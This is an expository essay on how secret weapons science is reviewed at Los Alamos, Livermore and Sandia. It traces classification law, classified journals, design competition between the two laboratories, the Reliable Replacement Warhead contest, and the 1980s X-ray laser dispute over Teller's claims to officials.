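# Scientific review under classification in nuclear weapons laboratories

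## How secret weapons science is done and who can check it

The United States designs its nuclear weapons at three government laboratories. Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico opened in 1943 to build the first atomic bombs, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California opened in 1952 to compete with it. Both design nuclear explosive packages, the part of a warhead that produces the nuclear explosion. Sandia National Laboratories, a division of Los Alamos until 1949, is responsible for nearly everything else. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), a study Congress ordered from the country's main scientific advisory body, lists Sandia's share as the radar, the neutron generator, the arming, fuzing and firing system, the controls on use, and fitting the whole package to a missile or aircraft. The National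 Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, oversees all three laboratories. They are large. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2022), for example, reported 8,172 employees and $2.8 billion in funding for 2021, about two-thirds of it for weapons.

Most scientists are not allowed to read these laboratories' weapons research, so the usual ways of catching scientific errors work poorly there. The government has spent decades building substitutes.

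### The weapon in outline

A modern American warhead has two stages. The first, called the primary, contains a plutonium core known as the pit. According to a public briefing by Los Alamos National Laboratory (2012), chemical high explosive drives the primary into a supercritical state, in which each splitting atom causes more than one other to split and the chain reaction grows. Designers strengthen the reaction with a little deuterium and tritium gas, a technique called boosting. These two heavy forms of hydrogen fuse in the heat and release neutrons that split more of the plutonium. X-rays then carry energy from the primary to the second stage, called the secondary, which also produces energy. The weapon's yield is the total energy released, measured in tons or kilotons of TNT.

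If a warhead's primary releases too little energy, the secondary does not ignite properly and the weapon fails. Much of the argument about American warheads has therefore been about the primary's margin, which is how far its expected energy release exceeds the minimum needed to ignite the secondary properly.

Until September 1992 the laboratories could settle many scientific arguments by exploding a device. The National Academies count 1,032 American nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, some of which gave results strikingly different from the best predictions. Their committee described a test as in some sense the "ultimate 'peer review'" of a design. However, *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006), the anthropologist Laura McNamara's study based on six years at Los Alamos, notes that tests cost too much for anyone to run a statistically useful number on one weapon. A complicated test could take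 years of preparation, hundreds of staff and tens of millions of dollars. In McNamara's account, a long run of successful tests did establish that the people who made the devices knew what they were doing. One senior designer asked McNamara, "Now who certifies the experts?" and complained that lawyers have a bar exam and doctors have medical boards, while weapon designers had only the tests.

### What the law forbids

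Congress created Restricted Data, a special legal category for nuclear secrets, in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions 1946 to the Present* (2002), the category covered all data on the manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material, and the use of that material to produce power, except data the proper authority had declassified. In 1954 Congress explicitly added weapon design to the definition.

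A fact about weapon design is restricted from the moment someone works it out until the government releases it, whereas ordinary government information becomes secret only when an official decides to classify it. The department also separates information from documents. When it declassifies a fact, that fact may appear in public, but a report containing it stays closed until reviewers have deleted everything that is still classified. An outsider can therefore learn a result without ever seeing the calculation behind it.

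A security clearance is official permission to see classified information, but it doesn't give the holder access to all of it. DCSA's *CNWDI Brief*, guidance from the Defense Department's security agency, limits disclosure of critical weapon design information to people who have the required clearance level, specific access to that kind of information, and a "need-to-know", meaning that their own work requires it. Two cleared physicists in neighboring offices may therefore be unable to discuss each other's problems. Classification can also harm the government itself. In *Security Classification of Information*, Arvin Quist includes among its harms the wrong decisions that officials make because someone kept a relevant fact from them.

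### What classification removes

Open science catches errors mainly by exposing work to people who have no stake in it. Researchers publish their methods and data along with their results. Other groups repeat the experiment or redo the calculation, and strangers, including rivals, look for mistakes without needing anyone's permission.

Weapons scientists write a great many classified papers. In *Removing Knowledge*, the historian Peter Galison judges that the classified literature as a whole is certainly no smaller than the open literature and very probably much larger. Classification reduces the number of people who can read a paper. It also makes replication rarer, because only a few institutions have both the permission and the equipment to repeat the work.

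A young Los Alamos designer told Debra Rosenthal, for her 1990 book *At the Heart of the Bomb*, "There's no jury. People can do very bad technical work here and nobody knows." The designer thought that colleagues mistook the physics of 1955 for the state of the art. The interview is reproduced in *Working with Secrets*, a collection posted by the Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns against the laboratory's weapons work. This is the view of one unhappy employee, selected by an author and then by a campaign group, and the laboratories did review work internally at the time. But the complaint fits the National Academies' finding that reviews between laboratories were rarer and less formal during the years of nuclear testing than they later became.

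### The cleared substitutes

Scientists in the national laboratories responded to secrecy by setting up classified versions of the institutions of science. *Secret Science*, by the historian Westwick (2000), describes a "classified community" with its own secret conferences, publications and interlocking committees. According to Westwick, scientists accepted this arrangement as a pragmatic and patriotic adjustment to the Cold War.

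The weapons research community had several journals. *Defense Research Review* was issued under a Livermore report number. The catalog of OSTI, the Energy Department's office for scientific documents, lists issues from 1990 and 1993 classified as Secret Restricted Data, with editors from Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia. Los Alamos also had a magazine, *Defense Science*, with a monthly supplement, and Livermore had a *Research Monthly*. The *Journal of Defense Research*, which the Pentagon's research agency sponsored from 1969, covered military research more widely. According to The Black Vault, an archive of released government papers, it printed "peer refereed" results. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy group that follows government secrecy, has reported that a Defense Science Board task force in 1985 rated the journal "mission essential" and the only classified journal of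 its type.

Los Alamos still runs a classified journal, *Weapons Review Letters*, and its recent contents give a rough measure of how much of its work becomes public. *An academic approach* (Spivey, 2026) describes two historical collections. The first had 46 papers on Manhattan Project experiments, 23 of which also appeared in an open journal. The second had 35 papers on early fusion research, 14 of which were unclassified. Half of the first collection and three-fifths of the second stayed out of the open journals, although the events they covered were about seventy years old. The titles are public, including one about "Errors in the Open Literature" on inventions attributed to Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, but a historian needs a clearance and permission to read the journal's version.

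Conferences restrict access in the same way, using guest lists where journals use subscriptions. Even a conference with a public web page can be held at a site with controlled entry. Sandia National Laboratories' *Nuclear Weapon Engineering Analysis Conference (NWEAC) 2025* (2025) told participants to register for entry to the Air Force base where Sandia is located.

British weapon designers can offer the American laboratories criticism from a second country's weapons program, which no American journal can provide. The U.S. Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut off nuclear exchanges between the wartime allies, and Britain tested its own bomb in 1952. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Mutual Defense Agreement* says exchanges resumed under a treaty signed on July 3, 1958, through which the three American laboratories now share information chiefly with Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. The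 U.S. Department of Energy's *The U.S.-U.K. Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024) ranks the treaty as the most comprehensive agreement of its kind that the United States has. In Hansard (2003), the record of the British Parliament, a defense minister listed twelve subjects on which joint working groups had exchanged technical information since 1997, including warhead physics, nuclear materials and computation. British designers are unusually well qualified as critics because they are responsible for their own country's warheads. But they are less independent than their separate program might suggest, because after 1962 Britain held its nuclear tests jointly with the United States in Nevada.

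The laboratories also guard against isolation by doing some of their science in the open. The National Academies ranked Los Alamos between second and fourth of seven Energy Department laboratories for publications in chemistry, depending on which journals one counts. *Collaboration in National Security and Classified Research*, also from the National Academies, describes contact with academic researchers as critical to keeping standards high in classified work. That seems right. Chemists who have to satisfy outside referees in their open work probably bring better habits to their classified work, although those referees never see the classified work itself.

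### Life inside the fence

MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997) recounts that Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist and former peace activist, spent two and a half years among the Livermore scientists. His book *Nuclear Rites* is the best-known study of them. Gusterson found that the scientists applied the secrecy rules quite unevenly. But in a passage that the Los Alamos Study Group reproduces, he says the rules consistently set the scientists apart as a privileged and somewhat isolated elite, instilled loyalty to the group, and put them under a vague surveillance that some came to carry out on themselves.

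Gusterson wrote in the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* that senior managers at both design laboratories told him the reliability of the stockpile ultimately rests on expert judgment. Designers at Livermore said their confidence came partly from how well experiments and computer codes converged and partly from how much they agreed with one another. Such agreement is weaker evidence when the experts trained together, use the same codes and seldom hear from outsiders, because they may share the same mistakes. One retired designer had warned Gusterson in 1995 that an inexperienced designer with a code is like a drunk driver, wrongly sure of his own judgment.

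### Who counts as a peer

"Peer review" covers a range of practices at the laboratories, so the 2015 National Academies study defined its terms. It defined traditional peer review as review by experts who are independent of the work "but who could have carried out that activity." Internal peers come from the same laboratory and do equivalent work on something else. External peers do equivalent work elsewhere. A red team sets out to find serious flaws.

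The committee classed outside expert review separately from peer review. Its example was JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists, many with security clearances, who study technical questions for the government. A JASON member may know more about plasma physics or statistics than anyone at Livermore but never have designed a weapon. The committee did not count such subject-matter experts as peers in the strict sense.

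Very few people meet the literal definition of an external peer. In the United States, the external peers for a Los Alamos explosive package work at Livermore, and vice versa. The choice of reviewer also depends on how serious a problem looks. When inspectors find a defect in a stored warhead, managers handle it themselves if it is minor, consult internal peers if its effect is unclear, and bring in external peers if it may be significant.

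Sandia has no rival laboratory, so it had to find independent reviewers internally. In the 1980s it set up a full-time assessment team that reported to the laboratory's director and deputy director instead of to the designers. In the 1990s it relied on its New Mexico and California sites to check each other. Its task was also easier because engineers can test a radar or a firing system thoroughly above ground.

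True peers and outside experts tend to miss different things. A peer knows where designs usually go wrong but may share the designer's assumptions or compete with the designer for money. An outside expert is less likely to have either problem but depends on the laboratory to explain what matters and provide the right data. The government can add people to either group when it wants to. In 1993, by Gusterson's account, it rushed through a security clearance for the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel in one day so that he could argue against the laboratory directors in front of the secretary of energy.

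### Three audiences for a secret claim

Much of what the laboratories report consists of dangerous-capability claims, which are statements that a weapon, technique or AI model can or cannot do a specified serious harm. Examples are "this warhead will still give its full yield after thirty years" and "this design will never work." The details an outsider would need to check such a claim would often also help them build the weapon.

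A claim based on classified weapons research may have to convince three audiences. The first is the laboratory's own designers and managers, who have the data and can follow the argument. The second is cleared officials, who include the president, cabinet secretaries, military commanders, and some members of Congress and their staff. They may see the evidence, but few of them can judge the physics, so they have to decide whether to trust the physicists. A Los Alamos policy analyst whom McNamara quotes wrote in 1987 that leaders' belief in their weapons "rests solely on the assurances given to those leaders by scientists" and on the scientists' credibility with them. The third audience is the uncleared public, which can't see the evidence but includes most of the world's physicists, many of whom could follow the argument if they were allowed to read it.

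A review that Congress requested shows how the same work can serve these audiences differently. In September 2013 the National Research Council, the National Academies' research arm, judged the science and engineering at the three laboratories "healthy and vibrant". *New report reviews science and engineering quality at national security laboratories* (2013) states that the committee found no quality problem that would prevent certification of the stockpile. In the body of the report, the committee also discussed computer modeling of how materials flow and mix, which is critical to judging warheads without nuclear tests. It found the work generally well executed and the staff at the state of the art, but it had concerns about "one strategic issue" connected with this work, which it set out in a classified annex.

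The laboratories and cleared officials could read the annex, question the committee and decide whether its concerns had an answer. The public learned that a concern existed and could infer that the committee did not consider it a quality flaw serious enough to block certification. But the public could not find out what the concern was or whether anyone had since resolved it.

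## Two competing laboratories: Los Alamos and Livermore from 1952

Until 1952, Los Alamos had no peer laboratory in the United States. During the Manhattan Project, its scientists developed two bomb concepts in parallel, an effort the National Academies regard as the original nuclear design competition. But both teams worked for the same laboratory, and no other American group knew enough to contradict its leaders about what was possible or worth pursuing.

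### Why the government founded a second laboratory

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Edward Teller, a physicist who had argued for a hydrogen bomb since the war, thought the United States should respond by building one and that Los Alamos was moving too slowly. He lobbied the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency then in charge of nuclear weapons, for a competing laboratory. According to *A Short History of the Laboratory at Livermore* (1998), published in Livermore's own *Science & Technology Review*, the commission resisted until the Air Force backed the idea in late 1951. Early the next year Ernest Lawrence, who had won a Nobel Prize for inventing the cyclotron, offered a branch of his Berkeley laboratory at a former naval air station where his staff already worked. The commission reversed its position by spring. Livermore opened on September 2, 1952,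 with 123 employees and a first-year budget of $600,000.

Teller's complaint about speed seems weak in hindsight. Los Alamos had set off the first thermonuclear test explosion in May 1951, and its Mike device released 10.4 megatons about two months after Livermore opened. These dates make it unlikely that competition between the laboratories produced the hydrogen bomb sooner. At most, the prospect of a rival may have hurried Los Alamos. The Washington Monthly has reported a different view among historians, that the laboratories' rancor was probably worth it because competition sped up the bomb.

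A second argument for the new laboratory was that it would reduce risk. The National Academies describe a belief at the time that people do better work when equally skilled rivals challenge them, and a hope that two laboratories would be less prone to groupthink and blind spots than one. The government therefore told Livermore to pursue designs "deliberately different from, but competitive with," those of Los Alamos. Its first director, the 32-year-old Herbert York, promised a "new ideas" laboratory. In practice this came to mean compact fission weapons and hydrogen bombs light enough for missiles, because Los Alamos was busy with large hydrogen bombs for the Air Force.

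### Three failures and a recovery

Livermore's first test, Ruth, took place on March 31, 1953, on a 300-foot steel tower in Nevada. More than half of the tower was still standing afterward. An engineer who was watching saw only a speck of light on the horizon. The second test, Ray, did no better eleven days later. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's fifty-year history repeats a legend that the staff used a 100-foot tower for Ray to make sure the explosion would destroy it. Koon, the laboratory's first thermonuclear test, followed in the Pacific in April 1954 and produced about a tenth of the megaton its designers expected.

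The yields below come from the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015), the official list. They cover Livermore's first five tests and its two largest of 1956.

| Test | Date | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | March 31, 1953 | 200 tons |
| Ray | April 11, 1953 | 200 tons |
| Koon | April 6, 1954 | 110 kilotons |
| Tesla | March 1, 1955 | 7 kilotons |
| Turk | March 7, 1955 | 43 kilotons |
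| Zuni | May 27, 1956 | 3.5 megatons |
| Tewa | July 20, 1956 | 5 megatons |

Los Alamos scientists enjoyed Livermore's first two test failures. *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory* (Bartman, 2023), a feature in Los Alamos's own magazine, recounts that they were still annoyed that the press had credited Livermore with their hydrogen bomb. The failures also led to more contact between the laboratories. Paul Peercy, who co-chaired the National Academies study, told Congress that the laboratories reviewed each other's work much more often after Livermore's first three tests failed.

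The 1955 tests made Livermore a plausible weapon designer, and that year it received its first assignment, a warhead for a Navy cruise missile. Its next assignment made its reputation. In the summer of 1956 the Navy was planning submarines that would each carry four 80-ton missiles, because existing hydrogen bombs were too heavy for smaller missiles. At a Navy-sponsored meeting at Nobska Point in Massachusetts, officers asked whether anyone could build a light warhead with a yield of about one megaton. By Teller's account, everyone there, including the Los Alamos representatives, said it could not be done soon. Teller promised that Livermore would deliver it in five years. The Navy deployed the warhead, the W47, on the Polaris missile in 1960.

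The Nobska meeting is probably the best early evidence of the value of having two laboratories. Los Alamos's experts had understated what a weapon could do. If they had been the only experts, the Navy would have had no good reason to doubt them.

### How a design competition worked

The National Academies count more than 50 formal competitions between the two laboratories during the Cold War, an average of more than one a year. Each began with a military requirement, such as a yield that had to fit inside a missile of a given size. Two teams then each produced a design and put it through internal review. Los Alamos worked with Sandia's engineers in Albuquerque, and Livermore worked with a separate Sandia branch that opened across from it in 1956.

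In a full competition, the teams went on to engineer and build a prototype. This step could eliminate a design before any explosion. Peercy told Congress that many early designs were impossible to build. Prototypes were also expensive, and the government did not pay for one every time. A nuclear test then showed whether the explosive package worked. The government selected a design for the military, and the factories put it into production.

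When a test fell short of expectations, the two laboratories shared the results and looked for the flaw together. The laboratory that lost a competition could learn from the winner's mistakes as well as its own. It also kept its designers employed and ready for the next requirement, because otherwise there would soon have been only one competent team.

The laboratories needed many explosions to work this way. Published totals differ, mostly because compilers differ on how to count joint tests with Britain and the two bombs dropped on Japan. The U.S. Department of Energy now lists 1,054 tests, of which 1,026 were American and 28 were joint. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* gives 1,030, following a 1994 edition of the official list that left out 24 joint tests. The department has since counted four more tests as joint, apparently safety trials on weapon storage and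 transport, which would explain the drop from 1,030 to 1,026. The National Academies' figure is 1,032, two more than the 1994 total. According to the Atomic Archive's *United States' Nuclear Tests*, the 1,032 total includes the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The number of explosions is higher, at 1,149, because 63 tests involved more than one.

The W88, a warhead for the Trident submarine missile, came from a late competition between the two laboratories. The military wanted a smaller warhead that would still reliably reach a set yield. The National Academies found that both laboratories produced notably smaller designs, which gave the military new options. Los Alamos's design went into service. Competition in those years also improved safety, for example through explosives that are much harder to set off by accident.

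Competition gives a laboratory a motive to find real faults in its rival's designs, but the same motive can make a doubtful fault look real. At the end of the Cold War, Livermore scientists reviewed the W88, a Los Alamos design, judged it unsafe and advised against building it. The Washington Monthly reports that they were mistaken and that Los Alamos took the verdict as an insult.

### Why competition should catch errors

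The case for two laboratories depends on four conditions, and it weakens if any of them fails.

Separate teams do the work at the two laboratories. A designer at the other laboratory gains from finding a flaw in a warhead, whereas a close colleague may need the goodwill of the person who designed it. Livermore's staff felt the rivalry strongly, and in the late 1980s one of them joked to Gusterson, "The Soviets are the competition, but Los Alamos is the enemy." Teller was milder about a dispute in the 1970s, saying that the laboratories needed each other "to keep each other honest".

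The teams must also use separate methods. Every computer code that simulates a nuclear explosion contains approximations that could produce a false result. The two laboratories use different codes and different equations of state for plutonium, the formulas relating its pressure, density and temperature. If both approaches give similar answers, the result probably doesn't depend on an approximation used by only one laboratory. If they disagree, at least one is wrong, and the teams know where to look for the error. According to the National Academies, a close comparison of the two plutonium models with the data settled some long-standing differences and reduced the uncertainty in weapon simulations.

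A second team catches more flaws when its methods are independent of the first team's. Suppose each team misses a certain kind of flaw one time in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it one time in a hundred. If the same wrong assumption causes every miss, both miss it one time in ten, and the second team's review increases confidence without catching any more of these flaws.

The third condition is comparable skill. Livermore in 1953 was separate and had new ideas, but it could not yet make a bomb work, so its criticism of a Los Alamos design would have deserved little weight. It needed about three years and several expensive failures to become a peer. A government that wants a second opinion on a secret technology can't create one quickly by hiring clever people and giving them clearances.

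Finally, competing laboratories need a test whose result neither controls. The laboratories chose what to explode and how to measure it, but no argument by Livermore's managers could have turned Ruth into a success. A nuclear test could also settle a dispute for officials who did not understand the physics. But most tests involved the explosive package and not the complete warhead, and a poor yield showed that something was wrong but not what it was. The National Academies reviewed several problems that peer reviewers had caught, including a mathematical error in a safety system, and concluded that nuclear testing would have revealed few if any of them.

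### Objections to the two-laboratory system

Competition between laboratories rewards bold promises. Teller said that "people's hair stood on end" when he returned from Nobska and told the Livermore staff about the warhead he had offered the Navy. The ideas that made it possible came in the summer of 1958, two years after the promise, and designers confirmed them in Pacific tests only months before a moratorium stopped American testing. Teller turned out to be right, but in 1956 he was betting that the warhead could be built, and the Navy had no way to know that he did not yet have the results to support his promise.

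Defenders can reply that testing exposes false promises, which is largely true of a warhead that the military expects within five years. It is less true of a more distant project, such as Livermore's X-ray laser in the 1980s, which Los Alamos eventually showed to be infeasible. Testing came late even for Polaris. Livermore changed the warhead during the moratorium, and Science & Technology Review attributes the designers' trust in the untested changes largely to computer models. The Navy put the missiles to sea in 1960, but no submarine launched one with a live warhead until May 1962. The warhead exploded as intended over the Pacific, in the only US test of a nuclear missile from launch through detonation.

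A more serious worry is that the two laboratories share assumptions. Both grew out of the Manhattan Project, and the University of California managed both for decades. Sandia's two branches were not fully separate either, since the Livermore branch relied on Albuquerque for components such as the radar. The clearest sign of a shared blind spot is the "energy balance" problem. In the 1960s, test data suggested that some of the energy designers expected from their devices was missing, which would violate a basic law of physics. The weapons generally worked, but for decades neither laboratory could fill this basic gap in the theory, despite hundreds of further tests. Bartman credits the solution to experiments that a Livermore team led by Omar Hurricane began in the early 2000s.

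The laboratories have become more closely connected since testing ended. Staff and managers move between them, and the Energy Department has encouraged them to share codes. They share supercomputers, and Livermore's newest warhead, the W87-1, will depend on Los Alamos for its plutonium pits and detonators. But Mark Herrmann, who runs weapons physics and design at Livermore, told Bartman that the laboratories deliberately keep their simulation codes separate. In 2016 Representative Jim Cooper of Tennessee asked whether review between the laboratories would suffer if the same people sat on both governing boards. The co-chairs of the National Academies study answered that the laboratories would avoid this danger as long as each director stayed vigilant. This is a weak safeguard, because a director who shares an assumption with the other laboratory is less likely to notice it.

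By 1988 Livermore had 8,200 employees and a budget of $896 million, though much of that paid for work other than weapons. One way to limit the cost of having two laboratories is to keep them from duplicating each other's work. *Warhead politics*, Sybil Francis's 1995 doctoral thesis on the two-laboratory system, lists an informal rule against duplication among the forces that shaped their work, along with military demand, congressional support for competition and Livermore's position as the "second lab". Such a rule makes two laboratories easier to defend in a budget hearing but less useful as checks on each other, because a laboratory can best judge a rival's answer when it has worked on the same problem.

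### The Reliable Replacement Warhead: a contest without a test

In the 2000s the government tried to revive design competition without nuclear explosions. The Reliable Replacement Warhead was a proposed new weapon for an aging stockpile. According to the National Academies, it had to be highly reliable, safer and more secure than existing warheads, and fairly easy to manufacture with fewer hazardous materials. The laboratories also had to be able to certify it without a nuclear test. Los Alamos and Livermore, each with its Sandia partners, spent about two years on rival designs.

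On March 2, 2007, the government announced that Livermore had won. Lenderman's article in the Santa Fe newspaper, *LANL Will Have Supporting Role in Livermore Weapon* (2007), reported the result as a defeat for Los Alamos. The directors of all three laboratories supported the decision in a joint statement.

Relations were much worse than the statement suggested. During the selection, each team had criticized the other's design at a large meeting attended by the designers, their managers, and officials from the Energy Department, NNSA and the Defense Department, who would choose and pay for the winner. The criticism led to substantive improvements in both designs, but the designers had not been able to hear the objections and answer them privately first. The National Academies found that the episode left deep resentment at both laboratories and a mistrust of NNSA that persisted in 2015.

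The lack of a nuclear test probably made this worse. Cold War designers could ignore a rival's criticism and wait for the test in Nevada. Without a test, an objection that impressed officials could decide the outcome whether or not it was correct. Congress canceled the program before either team had built a prototype, so the winner never got to show that it deserved to win, and nobody learned whether the factories could have made either design.

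A National Academies committee concluded that NNSA should put the requirements, objectives and selection criteria in writing before work starts. NNSA should also let the laboratories review each other's designs, and have scientists and engineers answer the criticisms among themselves, before anyone presents results to outside officials. The committee approved of the annual reviews the laboratories had since begun of each other's warheads, partly because no funding depends on them.

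The committee's larger concern was that real competition had stopped. The laboratories had held no full design competition since 1992, and the people with hands-on experience of designing and testing weapons would all be gone within about a decade. The committee recommended that Los Alamos and Livermore keep independent design teams with different methods, and that NNSA hold a series of contests in which the teams would design and build prototypes and test them without a nuclear explosion. These prototypes would never enter the stockpile. In written answers to Congress, the co-chairs suggested holding a contest perhaps every five years, with a few dozen laboratory staff and a modest additional cost.

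In the House Armed Services Committee transcript *National Academies Study on Peer Review and Design Competition* (2016), Peercy argued that simulation could not replace building prototypes, because the two laboratories' models gave different answers and someone had to find out which was right. Cooper doubted that the proposed design competitions would settle such questions, since they would stop short of a working weapon. "How do you make it real without it being real?" he asked. He also pointed out that foreign governments might see new American prototypes as a threat, which the National Academies committee had treated as outside its assignment.

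All fourteen committee members had endorsed the study, but Peercy acknowledged that some of the Academies' reviewers did not fully support its conclusions. Cooper asked to see their comments and learned that the Academies keep them confidential. He later asked in writing whether any committee member had a continuing contract with either design laboratory. The co-chairs described how the Academies screen members for conflicts of interest but did not answer yes or no.

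## The X-ray laser: disputed secret claims sent to the White House, 1983–1988

When Edward Teller promised the Navy a light missile warhead in 1956, designers from Los Alamos were present and could object. In the 1980s he made larger promises about another Livermore weapon, the X-ray laser, in secret letters to senior Reagan administration officials. Livermore's manager of weapon design thought the letters were too optimistic and in places wrong. He drafted corrections, but the laboratory's director preferred that he not send them.

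### A laser powered by a bomb

In a laser, an outside source of energy excites atoms, and light passing through them makes them release more light of the same wavelength in the same direction. This is much harder at short wavelengths. The science writer Jeff Hecht, in *The History of the X-ray Laser*, cites a 1975 estimate by Livermore physicists George Chapline and Lowell Wood that an atom stays excited for about 10⁻¹⁵ seconds times the square of the wavelength in angstroms (tenths of a nanometer). At 14 angstroms, an X-ray wavelength, that is a fifth of a trillionth of a second, so the energy has to arrive extremely fast. Ordinary mirrors don't work at these wavelengths, so the light can't bounce back and forth through the laser and has to build up in one pass along a thin rod.

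A nuclear explosion gives off enough X-rays, quickly enough, to power such a rod. Livermore first tried the idea in a Nevada test in September 1978, but equipment failed and Chapline got no measurements. By Hecht's account, two designs worked in a test on November 14, 1980, and the laboratory chose to develop the one with the more intense beam.

Three months later, a leak to the magazine *Aviation Week* made the missile defense plan public. One bomb in space would power about 50 rods, each 1 to 2.5 meters long and aimed at a different Soviet missile hundreds or thousands of kilometers away. The explosion would destroy the rods, but only after they had fired. Planners liked the idea because one missile can carry many warheads, and a beam that hit it on the way up would stop them all. Teller and Wood also expected the weapon to be smaller, lighter and deadlier than the orbiting chemical lasers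 that Congress was promoting. But engineers would have great difficulty keeping the thin rods pointed at their moving targets while the bomb's chemical explosives went off beside them.

Whether the laser could work as a weapon depended largely on its brightness, which is the power it sends into a given solid angle. Halving a beam's angular width quadruples its brightness, because the same power falls on a quarter of the area. Livermore set a brightness goal for its first design, Excalibur, and much of the later argument was about when anyone could reach it.

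Whether an X-ray laser was feasible mattered even to people who did not want to build one. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, later investigated the affair. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) explains that a Soviet X-ray laser might threaten American satellites. The design of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the missile defense program that President Reagan announced in March 1983, could therefore depend on whether such a laser would work.

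### The letter to Keyworth

On December 16, 1983, Livermore carried out a successful test called Romano, after failed sensors had spoiled an attempt in March. Six days later Teller wrote to George Keyworth, the president's science adviser, reporting "essentially quantitative agreement" between the laboratory's predictions and three factors it had measured in a test. He also considered the X-ray laser ready for engineering.

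Roy Woodruff, the associate director responsible for the program, drafted a reply dated December 28. He wanted to change Teller's phrase to "solid qualitative agreement". Before each test, Livermore scientists used computer models to predict the results. If the measurements came close to the predictions, they called the agreement quantitative and concluded that they generally understood the physics. They called a looser match qualitative. GAO found no agreed threshold, such as 80 percent, between the two.

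Woodruff also wanted Keyworth to know that many physics questions remained open and that nobody had established a military use for the laser. He thought Livermore could not begin engineering until further experiments had shown whether a weapon was feasible. Teller later explained that, as a theoretical physicist, he had considered the basic question answered once the device had lased, and everything after that to be "engineering". An official deciding on a budget would probably have taken "engineering" to mean a stage much closer to a weapon.

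Roger Batzel, Livermore's director, preferred that Woodruff not send the letter, and Woodruff did not. Batzel told GAO that Keyworth was a knowledgeable physicist who had been to briefings on the laser and knew Teller to be a "technical optimist". This was a fair point about Keyworth, who had led the physics division at Los Alamos, but it would not have applied to most officials.

Woodruff reached Keyworth anyway. He sent him and other officials a memorandum on January 13, 1984, and clarified Teller's letter at a brief meeting on February 15. But the memorandum weakens part of his complaint. For two of the three factors, Woodruff wrote that the results were "in excellent quantitative agreement with predictions", which is if anything stronger than Teller's wording. He kept "solid qualitative agreement" only for the third. The more serious disagreement was about engineering, and there his successor,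 George Miller, supported him, telling GAO that the laser had not been ready in 1983 and still was not.

### Super-Excalibur

During 1984 Livermore's theorists developed an idea called Super-Excalibur, a laser meant to be far brighter than Excalibur. Experimenters had begun work on possible components, but nobody had tried the concept in a nuclear test. On December 28 Teller described it in letters to Paul Nitze, the chief arms control negotiator, and Robert McFarlane, the president's national security adviser.

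Teller told Nitze that a single laser module "the size of an executive desk" could "potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force" if the missiles flew into its field of view. He told McFarlane that, with moderate support and "considerable luck", Livermore might achieve Super-Excalibur in principle within a few years. He also gave Nitze a date for reaching Excalibur's brightness, but GAO replaced it with "in the foreseeable future", so public readers still can't compare the forecast with what happened.

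Woodruff thought the letters made a "paper weapon" sound almost real. In a draft to Nitze dated January 31, 1985, he wrote that at current funding Livermore would not reach even Excalibur's brightness in the twentieth century. With about $150 million a year for several years, it could do so in the foreseeable future. A complete weapon system would then take more years and several billion dollars. He thought it "not impossible, but very unlikely" that anyone would ever build something like the desk-sized weapon.

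Teller's and Woodruff's forecasts for Excalibur were closer than they look. Woodruff accepted roughly the same date as Teller, but only if the government paid for the work. That condition would have mattered to an arms negotiator judging whether the United States was about to have the weapon.

Batzel again preferred that Woodruff not send the letter. He observed that nothing in Teller's letters broke the laws of physics and that Teller had included many qualifiers. He did not dispute Woodruff's technical comments, but he did not want a Livermore manager discussing budgets with Nitze, because funding requests were supposed to go through the Energy Department. He suggested that Woodruff make his case in person. Batzel could have resolved his objection by having Woodruff cut the sentences about money.

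Woodruff spent about two hours with Nitze on February 7 and went through Teller's letter in detail, but he left no document behind. He never wrote to McFarlane because he assumed Batzel would object to that letter too. He met two members of McFarlane's staff that month, but they did not discuss the X-ray laser. McFarlane therefore had Teller's written claims but no correction from Woodruff.

Woodruff was also more cautious inside Livermore than outside it. In a draft he circulated among colleagues in early February, he called Super-Excalibur a very good idea but said it was "much too early to sell this as anything more than a concept". He sent the Energy Department a different letter, in which he wrote more mildly that the physics might prove more difficult than Excalibur's. A week later he included the Super-Excalibur brightness goal in a presentation to a group of senators, though he gave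 no date for reaching it.

### The CIA briefing and the false readings

On April 23, 1985, Lowell Wood, Teller's protégé, briefed CIA director William Casey and the agency's general counsel. Wood gave a specific number of beams that one X-ray laser could aim independently, and listed five conditions that he said the nuclear tests had achieved.

Woodruff objected that the beams belonged to Super-Excalibur, which existed only as a calculation, and that Wood's illustrations made it look like working hardware. He also disputed two of the five conditions, saying that the tests had not reached the laser energy or efficiency Wood claimed. Even if they had, Wood's figure for "intrinsic" efficiency applied to a single beam and did not show that a complete weapon was possible. Woodruff could not get a meeting with Casey but gave his views to most of the others who had received copies of the briefing.

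Wood's energy and efficiency figures were wrong because they came from faulty instrument measurements, which Livermore believed at the time. The device that recorded the beam's power measured light from beryllium reflectors as the laser struck them. The reflectors contained oxygen, which also glowed when heated and made the beam seem brighter than it was. Without calibrating the reflectors separately, nobody could tell how much of the signal came from the laser. George Maenchen, a Livermore scientist, had warned in a memo soon after Romano that the reflectors might give off signals of their own.

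Los Alamos scientists found evidence to support this suspicion. In August 1984 they measured an X-ray laser by a different method in one of their own tests and got a much weaker result. After another apparent success at Livermore in March 1985, they calibrated the reflectors and showed that the readings were false. Livermore presented test results to the SDI office in June 1985 and had to return in July with revised figures, by which time Casey had already heard the old ones.

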